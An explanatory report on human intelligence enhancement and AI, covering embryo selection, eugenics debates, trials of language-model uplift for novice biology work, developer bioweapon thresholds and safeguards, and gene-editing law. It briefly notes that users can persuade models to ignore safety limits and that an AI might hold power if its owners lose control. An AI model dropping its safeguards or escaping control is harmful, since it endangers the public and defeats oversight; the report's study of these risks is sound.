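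Intelligence doesn't turn directly into power, however. In a 2018 study of Swedish men who had taken military tests, Renée Adams and her colleagues found that the median chief executive of a large company was only in the top 17% for cognitive ability. Enhanced people would therefore probably dominate mathematics or AI research well before they dominated business or politics. That is still worrying, because someone who controls a decisive technology may not need to win elections to gain power.

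In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen describes how an early group of enhanced people might go wrong without conspiring. Its members might know one another well, make the same mistakes and fail to correct them. Both they and everyone else might trust the group's judgement too much. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell when members were mistaken or lying.

Benson-Tilsen suggests that parents who try a controversial technology early might be unusually willing to ignore rules, and might push their children to serve a cause. Some of these children might become antisocial if other people persecuted them. But while enhanced people were still few and young, they would probably face more danger from everyone else than they posed.

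He also compares raising intelligence without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since an enhanced person would have a whole childhood to learn restraint. But selecting for IQ does have a related weakness, because parents can select only for what tests measure.

### Who can afford it?

The historian Bess worries that enhancement could damage society even if no one means any harm. He argues that if only the rich can buy the most powerful enhancements, the gap between them and everyone else will widen.

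Parents can already buy the weakest form of enhancement, embryo selection. According to Mother Jones, Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for IQ and hundreds of health conditions for a few thousand dollars, on top of the cost of fertility treatment. In the United States, one cycle of treatment typically costs $15,000 to $25,000, and only about 2.6% of babies are born through it.

Nobody knows how many parents choose embryos by predicted IQ, or how rich those parents are. Mother Jones reports that patients test embryos in 44% of American fertility treatment cycles, but those tests look for extra chromosomes and single-gene disorders. Nucleus says it has analysed thousands of embryos, but 5,000 embryos would come from only 1,000 families if each couple had five. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says some of the company's clients care a lot about IQ and others don't care at all.

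The current evidence therefore supports Bess on access but not yet on the effect. An expected gain of two to seven IQ points is small compared with what money already buys. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by roughly one to five points, so selection might raise a child's IQ as much as a year or two of extra education.

The gap could grow over several generations, because children inherit the selected genes. Suppose a family gains 5 points by selection in every generation. If its members always have children with partners from unselected families, each generation loses half the accumulated gain before adding its own 5 points, so the total rises from 5 to 7.5, then 8.75, and never exceeds 10. If their partners always come from families that select equally hard, the gains add up to 20 points after four generations. A hereditary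 caste, which Mother Jones raises as a possibility, would therefore take about a century to form by this method, and would depend on whom people marry as well as on what they can afford.

Strong enhancement could open a gap of that size in one generation. The price of enhancement might eventually fall, as the price of reading DNA has. According to Mother Jones, the first human genome cost $3 billion, and a typical one cost about $1,000 in 2019. Collecting eggs and transferring embryos will stay expensive for longer because they take skilled staff. Governments could pay, as Israel does for fertility treatment and genetic testing for up to two births per family. But Israel's aim is largely to prevent Tay-Sachs disease, and fewer taxpayers may want to fund higher IQs.

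### Keeping up

Bess also expects each improvement to raise the standard for normal performance, so that people need constant upgrades just to keep up. This applies best to drugs and implants, because adults can't replace the genome their parents chose. If embryos were enhanced, the pressure would fall on parents, and each generation might feel outdated beside the next.

Parents already spend heavily on this kind of competition. About 80% of South Korean schoolchildren received private tutoring in 2024, at a total cost of roughly 29 trillion won. The government banned most tutoring in 1980, but many families evaded the ban, and the Constitutional Court overturned it in 2000. Competition for university places is partly wasteful, because if every applicant improves equally, the same people get in. Raising intelligence would be less wasteful than tutoring if it also led to more discoveries,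 but families would still feel pressure to compete.

Bess's third worry, that people might form groups around their enhancements, is harder to test because the first screened children are still very young. A few extra IQ points are an unlikely basis for an identity, since nobody can see them and most of a child's intelligence doesn't come from screening. Members of the Deaf community, by contrast, share a language, schools and a history, and some oppose technology that would reduce their numbers. Strongly enhanced children who attended special schools and faced hostility outside them could develop a similar loyalty to one another.

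### What capable AI changes

If AI can do intellectual work cheaply, employers will pay less for a high IQ, and parents will have less reason to pay for screening to raise their children's IQ. In a 2007 study of Americans in their forties, Jay Zagorsky found that each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. If the whole difference were due to intelligence, a gain of 5 points would be worth about $1,200 to $3,100 a year, enough to repay the cost of screening within a few years of starting work. For a time, however, AI might raise the pay of people who are good at directing it, which would give parents more reason to pay for screening.

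Zagorsky found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. This matters because AI may shift income from workers to people who own computers and companies. Inequality could then grow even while intelligence became less valuable in the job market. The owners could also buy enhancement for their children, and several investors in embryo companies already have large stakes in AI. When Mother Jones asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop billionaires from taking over the technology, he said he hadn't thought about it much.

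Malcolm Collins, an early investor in Bootstrap Bio, expects a society with genetic haves and have-nots to be much less equal but also much better for the poor, just as poor Americans today have phones and refrigerators. He may be right about living standards, but his prediction leaves open whether the poor would keep any political power.

AI could also make it easier for a small group to seize control. In the past, anyone who wanted to rule needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse or change sides. A group with obedient AI systems could do without many of those people. This would help enhanced and unenhanced conspirators alike, so access to the best AI would probably matter more than another 30 IQ points.

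### Four cases

Suppose that "fast" AI means machines that outperform human experts before 2040, and "fast" enhancement means that clinics can safely add 30 IQ points by then. Children born around 2040 would start work around 2060. The four combinations give power to different people:

| | Slow enhancement | Fast enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast AI** | The companies and governments that control AI, or the AI itself if they lose control | Much the same, but the owners can also enhance their children |
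| **Slow AI** | Mostly those who hold power today | At first, whoever controls the clinics; from about 2060, increasingly the enhanced |

If AI advances quickly and enhancement slowly, no strongly enhanced people will exist when the important decisions are made. The evidence on timing makes this the most likely case. Enhanced people would then pose little danger, because machines or their owners would already hold the power that people feared the enhanced might take.

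Rapid progress in AI might also speed up enhancement, but the enhanced children would still be at school, or not yet born, when machines overtook human experts. They could matter later as heirs, voters or people unusually able to understand what the machines were doing. By then, an economic advantage would also have become a biological one, which could last after the money that paid for it was gone.

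If both technologies develop slowly, embryo selection adds a few IQ points per generation in families that can pay. Governments would have decades to subsidise access or restrict particular uses, and Bess's worries would resemble existing arguments about private education.

Enhanced people would have the most power if AI advanced slowly and enhancement advanced quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for roughly this, since they want to halt AI and then enhance researchers. For the first twenty years, the governments or investors who decided which families got access would hold the power. Later, if an enhanced team learned to build superintelligence, it could choose the machine's goals. The motives of a few hundred people would then matter more than at any earlier point in history, so safeguards against a power grab would matter most in this scenario.

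### Is it eugenics?

The philosopher Émile Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of "digital eugenics". In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that they want to stop AI only until it can help create posthumans who would replace our species. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he doesn't mind humanity being replaced by a better organism and is "concerned that the organism won't be better". Yudkowsky also said that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another, but added that this isn't the choice people face.

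These quotations make it fair to ask what Yudkowsky wants in the very long run. In one, he questioned whether having an ordinary child would be ethical once parents could have a transhuman one, and compared it to deliberately having "a very crippled child". That attitude could easily lead to pressure on parents. But the Truthdig article doesn't discuss embryo screening, and replacing humanity with digital minds is very different from helping a couple choose an embryo. Torres leaves open whether the couple does anything wrong.

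The Center for Genetics and Society focuses its criticism on reproduction. *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* lists a new era of eugenics and new forms of inequality and discrimination among the risks. In a Center for Genetics and Society (2025) article, Pete Shanks accepts that screening companies would almost certainly disavow racial hierarchies, but argues that they continue an old eugenic idea when they present "better babies" as a good investment for families and the nation.

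At least one person in the industry, Anomaly, has openly made the connection to eugenics. According to Mother Jones, his 2018 paper "Defending Eugenics" expressed worry about "bad effects on the gene pool" if educated women had few children. The paper gives critics good reason to doubt that concern for the gene pool has disappeared, although a company can employ someone with such views and still leave its customers free to choose.

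Benson-Tilsen replies to the charge of eugenics in *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*. He thinks eugenics rests on the belief that some traits are good, that they affect everyone, and that "we" should therefore give them to future children. He thinks the mistake is letting a state, a scientific committee or a majority decide for everyone. He compares this to arguing that some statements are better than others, so a ministry should make people say the good ones. Under his alternative, genomic emancipation, parents would decide for their own children and the state would mostly stay out.

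He thinks a policy can be eugenic even if it forces nobody, as it would be if a government paid only light-skinned people to have children. He therefore wants subsidies to be neutral, and would accept vouchers that any parent could spend at a clinic but not vouchers for having a child without autism. He also proposes strict privacy, limits on genetic discrimination, and competition among clinics so that no owner can steer a whole population.

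These rules address the fear of state eugenics better than the fear of social pressure, which Benson-Tilsen calls an open question. If employers, schools and relatives all favoured the same traits, millions of parents choosing freely could produce much the same result as a government programme. Children whose parents refused might be at a disadvantage.

Benson-Tilsen urges parents not to make their sons 6 feet 8 inches tall, because everyone loses if all parents do it. A commenter on *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* pointed out that his principles seem to rule out any practical way of stopping them, leaving only moral persuasion. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged "a significant tension" between leaving decisions to families and preventing such races. Another commenter thought the race for height would end by itself, since height would stop being impressive once anyone could buy it. A race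 for intelligence is less likely to end that way, because intelligence is useful even when it impresses nobody.

His principles are also in tension with his reason for promoting the technology. He wants more highly intelligent people partly because he thinks they could save humanity from AI, but he also holds that no benefit to society can justify making anyone have particular genes. He can therefore pursue his goal only indirectly, by giving parents better tools. This is consistent as long as enough parents choose intelligence. If most of them chose health or height instead, he would have to accept that the plan had failed, but a government that believed human survival depended on the plan might not.

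Parental choice also leaves out the person it affects most, because an embryo can't consent. Benson-Tilsen regards the parents as the best available substitute, and adds that society should listen especially carefully to children whose parents used the technology. Those children's complaints could change what clinics offer to later families, but would come too late to change the children's own genes.

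## Does the combination raise the risk of engineered pandemics?

AI probably raises the risk of engineered pandemics more than human enhancement does, and much sooner. An AI model can help anyone who has access to it, including people who already want to do harm, whereas strongly enhanced people won't start work for decades. But no published trial has shown that AI makes an untrained person much more likely to succeed in a biology laboratory. The evidence that newer models are more dangerous comes mainly from the companies that make them.

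### When knowledge is enough

In the twentieth century, nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put similar destruction, including engineered disease, within reach of individuals. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", he wrote, and he called the danger knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He was thinking partly of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, and he thought it lucky that Kaczynski hadn't been a molecular biologist.

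A person can know what a procedure involves and still be unable to carry it out. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, buildings and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread disease apparently all failed. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them. Both cases suggest that skill and access mattered more than information. But they predate AI that can answer a beginner's questions at every step, and such AI might supply some of the missing skill.

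### Persson and Savulescu's argument

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu applied a similar worry to cognitive enhancement. They argued that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Science lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and among billions of people, a few will want to do so. Only a very large moral improvement in humanity could rule this out, and nobody yet knows how to produce one. Until then, they concluded, scientific progress makes things worse in one respect, and cognitive enhancement adds to the harm by speeding up science.

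They therefore wanted research into moral enhancement, such as drugs or genetic changes that make people more altruistic, and thought a safe and effective method should be compulsory. In a later paper, Persson adds that everyday morality evolved in small societies with primitive technology, so it is not demanding enough for people whose technology can affect the whole world for centuries.

Invented numbers show how the argument works. If *N* people are capable of a serious attack and a fraction *m* of them attempt one each year, then

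attempts per year = *N* × *m*

Suppose *m* is one in a million and one attempt in twenty succeeds.

| Capable people | Attempts | Chance of an attempt within ten years | Chance of a successful attack within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | one a century | 10% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | one a decade | 63% | 5% |
| 1 million | one a year | over 99% | 39% |
| 10 million | ten a year | over 99% | 99% |

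Nobody becomes more malicious as we go down the table. The risk rises only because more people are capable.

The table assumes that *m* stays the same as the group grows, which may be wrong. Today's experts have spent years working under supervision and have careers to lose. People who gained the same abilities quickly and alone might be more dangerous on average, particularly if some sought those abilities in order to hurt people.

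Enhancement would also probably not add many people to the group able to engineer a pathogen. Roughly 180 million people already have an IQ above 130, and hardly any of them could do it, because they lack the training, equipment and interest. A million enhanced people would increase that number by about half a percent. Persson and Savulescu's argument is stronger if enhancement adds to the group indirectly. A few extraordinary scientists could make discoveries that simplify biology for everyone, and the number of capable people would then grow even if every enhanced person was kind.

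### Harris's objections

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the British philosopher Harris (2010) rejected nearly every step of Persson and Savulescu's argument. They had illustrated the first step with a gunman who killed 32 people in a few minutes, and remarked that it is almost never possible to save that many lives so quickly. Harris answered with the airline passenger who overpowered a bomber in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. Vaccination has also saved lives on the scale that epidemics have taken them.

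The passenger is a weak counterexample, because he could save 290 people only by happening to sit near the attacker, who had chosen the time and place. Vaccines are a better counterexample. Harris suggests that if someone engineered a new disease, cognitively enhanced scientists might produce a vaccine in time. That depends on how much enhancement helps each side. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a success does. If a hundredfold increase in capable people leads to a hundredfold increase in attempts, defenders have to cut the product of the other two factors a hundredfold to keep the risk the same.

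Harris also pointed out that disasters can come from incompetence, which kindness doesn't fix. A well-meaning scientist can have a laboratory accident, and a more intelligent one might be less likely to. This is a gap in Persson and Savulescu's argument, but it doesn't reduce the danger from people who intend harm.

Harris next objects that while humanity waited for moral enhancement, people would go on dying from causes that faster science might have prevented. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that a ban on cognitive enhancement would also threaten the development of moral enhancement itself. Persson and Savulescu said they had not tried to settle whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers. Harris thought this disingenuous, because elsewhere they called the added risk unacceptable.

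Whether a delay would save more lives than it loses depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a twenty-year delay forgoes treatments that would have saved 100,000 lives a year, or two million in total. If the delay also lowers by one percentage point the chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people, it saves ten million lives in expectation, more than the treatments would have. A reduction of only a tenth of a point would save one million, which is too few to make up for the lost treatments.

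Harris's deepest objection is that moral enhancement could take away freedom. He thinks virtue requires being able to do wrong, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would also destroy virtue. Persson and Savulescu replied with a dilemma in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. If people can be free even when their choices are fully determined, moral enhancement only makes them choose as a morally perfect person already does. If freedom requires choices that are not fully determined, no treatment can control those choices completely, so people would still be free.

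A treatment that leaves people free to do wrong, as in the second half of this reply, can't guarantee that nobody will, and the original argument seemed to require a guarantee. But partial success would still be useful. If moral enhancement cut *m* by 90%, a million capable people would make one attempt a decade instead of one a year.

Robert Sparrow objects to moral enhancement on political grounds in *Better living through chemistry*. He holds that a person can be unfree because someone else has the power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. Whoever ran a moral enhancement programme would have that power over everyone in it, and Sparrow expects any technology for shaping behaviour to do more harm than good in practice. A compulsory programme would be especially worrying, since a government that could make people more altruistic could probably make them more obedient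 too.

AI developers can attempt something close to what Persson and Savulescu wanted without altering anyone's brain. A model that helps with research but refuses to help with weapons gives users more intelligence with a moral limit on its use. Users remain free to look elsewhere, which weakens the method because they may find a model with weaker limits. They may also persuade the original model to ignore its limits.

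### Does AI already widen the group?

The best direct evidence is a randomised trial in a working laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 trying to teach themselves basic molecular biology techniques. Half could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety filters switched off, while the other half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

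Experts and experienced forecasters had expected AI to make a large difference, predicting success rates of 27% with it and 12% without. But so few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The pooled analysis suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have no effect, or even make novices less likely to succeed, but a very large benefit is unlikely. People with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

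The participants' accounts are consistent with AI providing a modest benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. People with AI found it less helpful at the end than in the second week. Some may have used it badly, since 40% of them never gave a model a picture of their work.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used models of about the same age but got a very different result. Their 57 participants answered difficult biology questions and solved design problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better on their own than when novices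 used them.

Together, the two studies suggest that by mid-2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge Joy worried about but little of the practical skill. They also show that a test on a computer can be a poor guide to what happens in a lab.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger trial, published by Amazon, in which 527 non-experts planned imaginary attacks on paper. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which people had used the company's unreleased model. The trial found no material uplift for biological weapons. It confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, and Amazon says it retrained the model and found that the effect no longer passed its threshold.

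The finding on biology is reassuring but limited. Amazon was testing its own product, and a written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. The test for material uplift was also strict. AI had to improve ratings by at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans that people had already drafted.

No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with the much stronger models of 2026. A member of Hong's team argues in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that researchers should run such trials about every six months. Four new frontier models came out during the team's own trial, which cost $1.9 million, an amount the industry can afford. The team member also warns that the trial addressed only one danger, novices learning laboratory work.

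AI could also help people who are already experts, and *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that this will matter more than help for novices and will come first. Suppose that ten million novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of being able to engineer a pathogen, that 10,000 trained biologists each have a one-in-ten chance, and that AI doubles everyone's chance. That would add ten capable novices and a thousand capable biologists. Measuring how much AI helps experts would be hard, because researchers would have to recruit teams of experts and decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved.

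Even a large effect in the laboratory might not raise the overall risk in proportion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This estimate is a judgement, but it makes sense if an attacker has to overcome several obstacles and AI helps with only some of them.

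### What the developers have concluded

AI companies decide how to release models without waiting for trials. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was applying stronger safeguards as a precaution.

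Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, a conclusion it held "with some uncertainty".

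Anthropic had already become less confident in its judgements about CB-2 by June, when it described its conclusion that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers with plenty of resources. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1, and it later did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

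A CB-1 rating and the result of Hong's trial can both be right, though they may seem to conflict. The rated models are about a year newer than the ones in the trial. A person with a basic technical background may also use advice better than someone who has barely worked in a laboratory. And a cautious company will apply a threshold when a model *might* have reached it, whereas researchers running a trial look for proof of an effect.

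Outsiders can check little of this. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but notes that this conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also estimates that, on one automated design task, Anthropic gave human participants two to ten times the resources it gave the model, which could make the model look weaker than it is.

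The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although outside testers had examined it for other dangers. Anthropic's June statement that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers also seems to lack outside confirmation, as does Amazon's finding of no material uplift in biology. A company has a commercial reason to call its model safe, but it can also gain prestige by calling the model powerful, so it is hard to guess whether errors in these claims overstate or understate the risk. The reviewers suggest giving the unpublished data to an outside group and letting it state its conclusions publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has done this for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports.

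### Which tools do the two fields share?

Enhancing children and engineering pathogens would involve some of the same general-purpose biology tools, but each field also has its own methods.

| Tool | Use in human enhancement | Use in pathogen engineering | Effect of controlling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models trained on DNA and proteins | yes | yes | affects both, unless developers limit particular data or uses |
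| Made-to-order DNA | yes | yes | affects both, but sellers can single out dangerous orders |
| Gene editing | yes | yes | affects both, and much of medicine |
| General AI assistants | yes | yes | affects both, and most other research |
| Polygenic scores | yes | no | affects enhancement only |
| Growing, testing and transferring embryos | yes | no | affects enhancement only |
| Work with dangerous pathogens | no | yes | affects pathogen research only |

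A ban on polygenic scores or embryo editing would therefore do almost nothing to prevent a pandemic. There may be other good reasons for such a ban, including safety and inequality. Controls on pathogen research would likewise not affect embryo selection.

The shared tools are harder to control, but a regulator can often separate the dangerous uses from the rest. The genome model Evo 2, for example, was trained without the genomes of human viruses, which does little to hinder research on human intelligence. Companies that sell DNA can also compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, which ordinary human DNA should rarely match.

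General AI assistants are the most difficult case, because the same question can come from a student, a vaccine designer or an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. For this reason, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. This protects against misuse but has a serious drawback, since it also turns away people working on enhancement, cancer and vaccines.

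Anthropic lets vetted people and organisations use a less restricted version of its model. This works better than a single rule for everyone, provided the vetting is good and the company keeps control of the model. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards of 2025. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards, but they can't do much about models that anyone can download and modify.

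Strong enhancement would require hundreds of accurate edits in an embryo that then grows into a healthy child. Most of the work needed for this concerns human development and would be of little use to someone altering a microbe. Better general-purpose AI models of DNA would help with both, which is another reason to expect the added danger to come from AI rather than embryo research.

### AI on the side of defence

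Defenders can also use AI, with the advantages that they can work openly, share data and hire as many specialists as they can pay for.

Faster detection may be the most valuable contribution. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, and software can look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. AI could help separate a real threat from the vast number of harmless microbes, and might recognise signs that someone had engineered an organism. If infections double every *d* days, catching an outbreak *t* days sooner reduces the number of people infected at that point by a factor of

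2^(*t*/*d*)

If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier means detecting it with one-sixteenth as many infections. If total harm fell in the same proportion, a hundredfold increase in the number of people able to engineer a pandemic would still make the expected harm about six times as high as before.

Design accounts for only a small part of the delay in producing a vaccine. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved only days. AI could help more if it were used before an outbreak, for example to develop vaccines that protect against a whole family of viruses, so that safety tests and factories are ready. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine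 fund, wants to cut the time from identifying a new threat to having a vaccine to 100 days.

AI can also improve the screening of DNA orders. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that screening software often missed harmful proteins redesigned with AI. The team worked with the software's developers to fix the problem before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

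Some of the best defences need no AI. Clean indoor air and good protective masks work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. They would also save lives in natural epidemics, so they are worth paying for even if no one attempts an attack.

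## Which rules apply, and what do they miss?

At the end of 2026, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, China, the UK and most of Europe. Choosing an embryo by its predicted IQ is legal in the United States but not in the UK. American rules on buying synthetic DNA apply only to recipients of federal research funding. The EU and California require developers of the most powerful AI models to assess biological risks. Each rule covers one kind of product or procedure, so a company that uses several can do much of its work without any regulator reviewing how they are combined.

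### A ban that Congress has to renew

The United States has no permanent law against making a baby from an edited embryo. It relies instead on a rider, a provision that Congress attaches to the yearly budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (Cohen and Adashi, 2016) dates the first version to 18 December 2015. The version for the 2026 budget year is section 734 of *119th Congress Public Law 37* (U.S. Congress).

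The rider forbids FDA staff to acknowledge an application to use edited embryos and treats it as never received. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product in people must first apply to the FDA, and the trial can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from reviewing applications to use edited embryos, some might have taken effect by default. Under the rider, the 30 days never start, and a clinic that went ahead anyway would be running an illegal trial.

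The rider doesn't stop a private company from editing embryos in a dish, although some states restrict embryo research. *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion group, explains that another budget provision, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. The federal government has little say in how private companies do this research.

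The ban is a budget rider, so it can lapse when the budget expires. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, reports that a stopgap law largely kept 2026 funding levels in place until 11 December. Stopgaps usually keep the old conditions too. The House's budget bill for 2027 repeats the rider (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026), but as of early December the Senate had passed none of its budget bills. The White House was preparing for another stopgap, to last until 31 March. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) notes that this would let the incoming Democratic majorities reconsider riders in general.

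Democrats have tried to drop this rider before. In 2019, a House subcommittee they controlled left it out, but the full committee put it back. Scientific American quoted the rider's sponsor, Robert Aderholt, as saying that embryo editing had "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences". Scientists and ethicists who opposed the rider said that without it, the FDA could review these requests as it reviews other new therapies. They are right that ending the rider wouldn't immediately make edited pregnancies legal, since each trial would still need the FDA's permission, though the FDA would then be free to grant it.

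### Criminal law and treaties elsewhere

The main treaty on the subject is the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention, which about 30 countries have ratified. Article 13, reprinted in the Council's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*, permits changes to the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes", and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. After CRISPR made editing much easier, a committee spent several years reconsidering the article. According to the Council's *Genome editing technologies*, the committee decided in 2021 that the conditions for changing the article "were not met", and a year later it adopted clarifications instead.

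The committee clarified that Article 13 covers research as well as treatment, as Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* (2022) reports. Scientists may edit embryos or gametes for research relevant to a permitted purpose, but nobody may then use them for procreation, according to a condition quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). The committee also defined the permitted purposes, which Lwoff's *Bioethics considerations on gene editing* ties to a disease or disorder "defined in accordance with internationally accepted medical standards". Gene therapy to make a healthy adult more intelligent would fail that test, even though the adult's children wouldn't inherit the change. Article 13 probably comes closer than any other international rule to separating treatment from enhancement, but it applies only to changes in the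 genome, so it doesn't cover drugs, implants or the choice between unaltered embryos.

The treaty leaves penalties to each country. The UK never signed it, but under the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, a person who places an edited embryo in a woman can go to prison for up to ten years. Researchers may edit embryos if they have a licence from the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and don't keep the embryos for more than 14 days.

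China had no specific crime for what He Jiankui did, so in 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. Ethics guidelines from 2024 still allow laboratory research.

Japan had a similar gap. It prohibited edited pregnancies but had no penalty for violations. The Ukrainian report *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному* (UA.News) describes a law of 17 July 2026 that makes it a crime to transfer edited embryos, eggs or sperm into a person's body. The penalties take effect on 24 July 2027. Basic research remains legal, but ministries must supervise it.

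International bodies have so far offered only advice. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee published a framework to help governments design their own oversight. The committee recommended an international registry of gene-editing trials and a way for scientists to report unethical work. It tested its advice on hypothetical cases, including one about a dishonest clinic and one about editing to improve athletic performance. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on using edited embryos, eggs or sperm to have children. The call is not legally binding, though a member company that ignored it might lose its standing in the field.

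Françoise Baylis and her colleagues surveyed the world's rules in 2020 and found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with exceptions. No country explicitly allowed such pregnancies. Many countries had no clear rule, and a company looking for somewhere to work would study those first.

### Choosing an embryo

Embryo selection is much less regulated than editing. In the United States, before parents use a polygenic score, no federal agency checks whether it predicts what the seller claims. Laboratories must meet general quality standards, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against false advertising. The FDA tried to extend its device rules to tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, but a federal court struck down the attempt in March 2025. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024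 against using polygenic scores to choose embryos in ordinary practice, but clinics don't have to follow that advice.

Mexico also has no national law specifically on assisted reproduction, so clinics and patients largely decide. Germany and France, by contrast, generally allow embryo testing only for serious inherited disease.

British law lists the permitted reasons for testing an embryo, and predicted intelligence is not among them. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some couples had got round this by using data-protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company for scoring. The regulator says clinics may not choose embryos on that basis. But a couple with several healthy embryos can ask for a particular one without giving their real reason, and a clinic would find that hard to detect.

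Article 12 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, limits tests that predict genetic disease to health purposes and related research. Read literally, it does not apply to a test that predicts only IQ. A judge might well decide that if even disease tests need a health purpose, tests that predict IQ are not allowed at all, but countries that want to ban such tests would do better to write the ban into their own law.

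### Buying synthetic DNA

US guidance on screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences and checking customers was voluntary from 2010. The Biden administration made following it a condition of federal funding, but a 2025 executive order suspended that requirement, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

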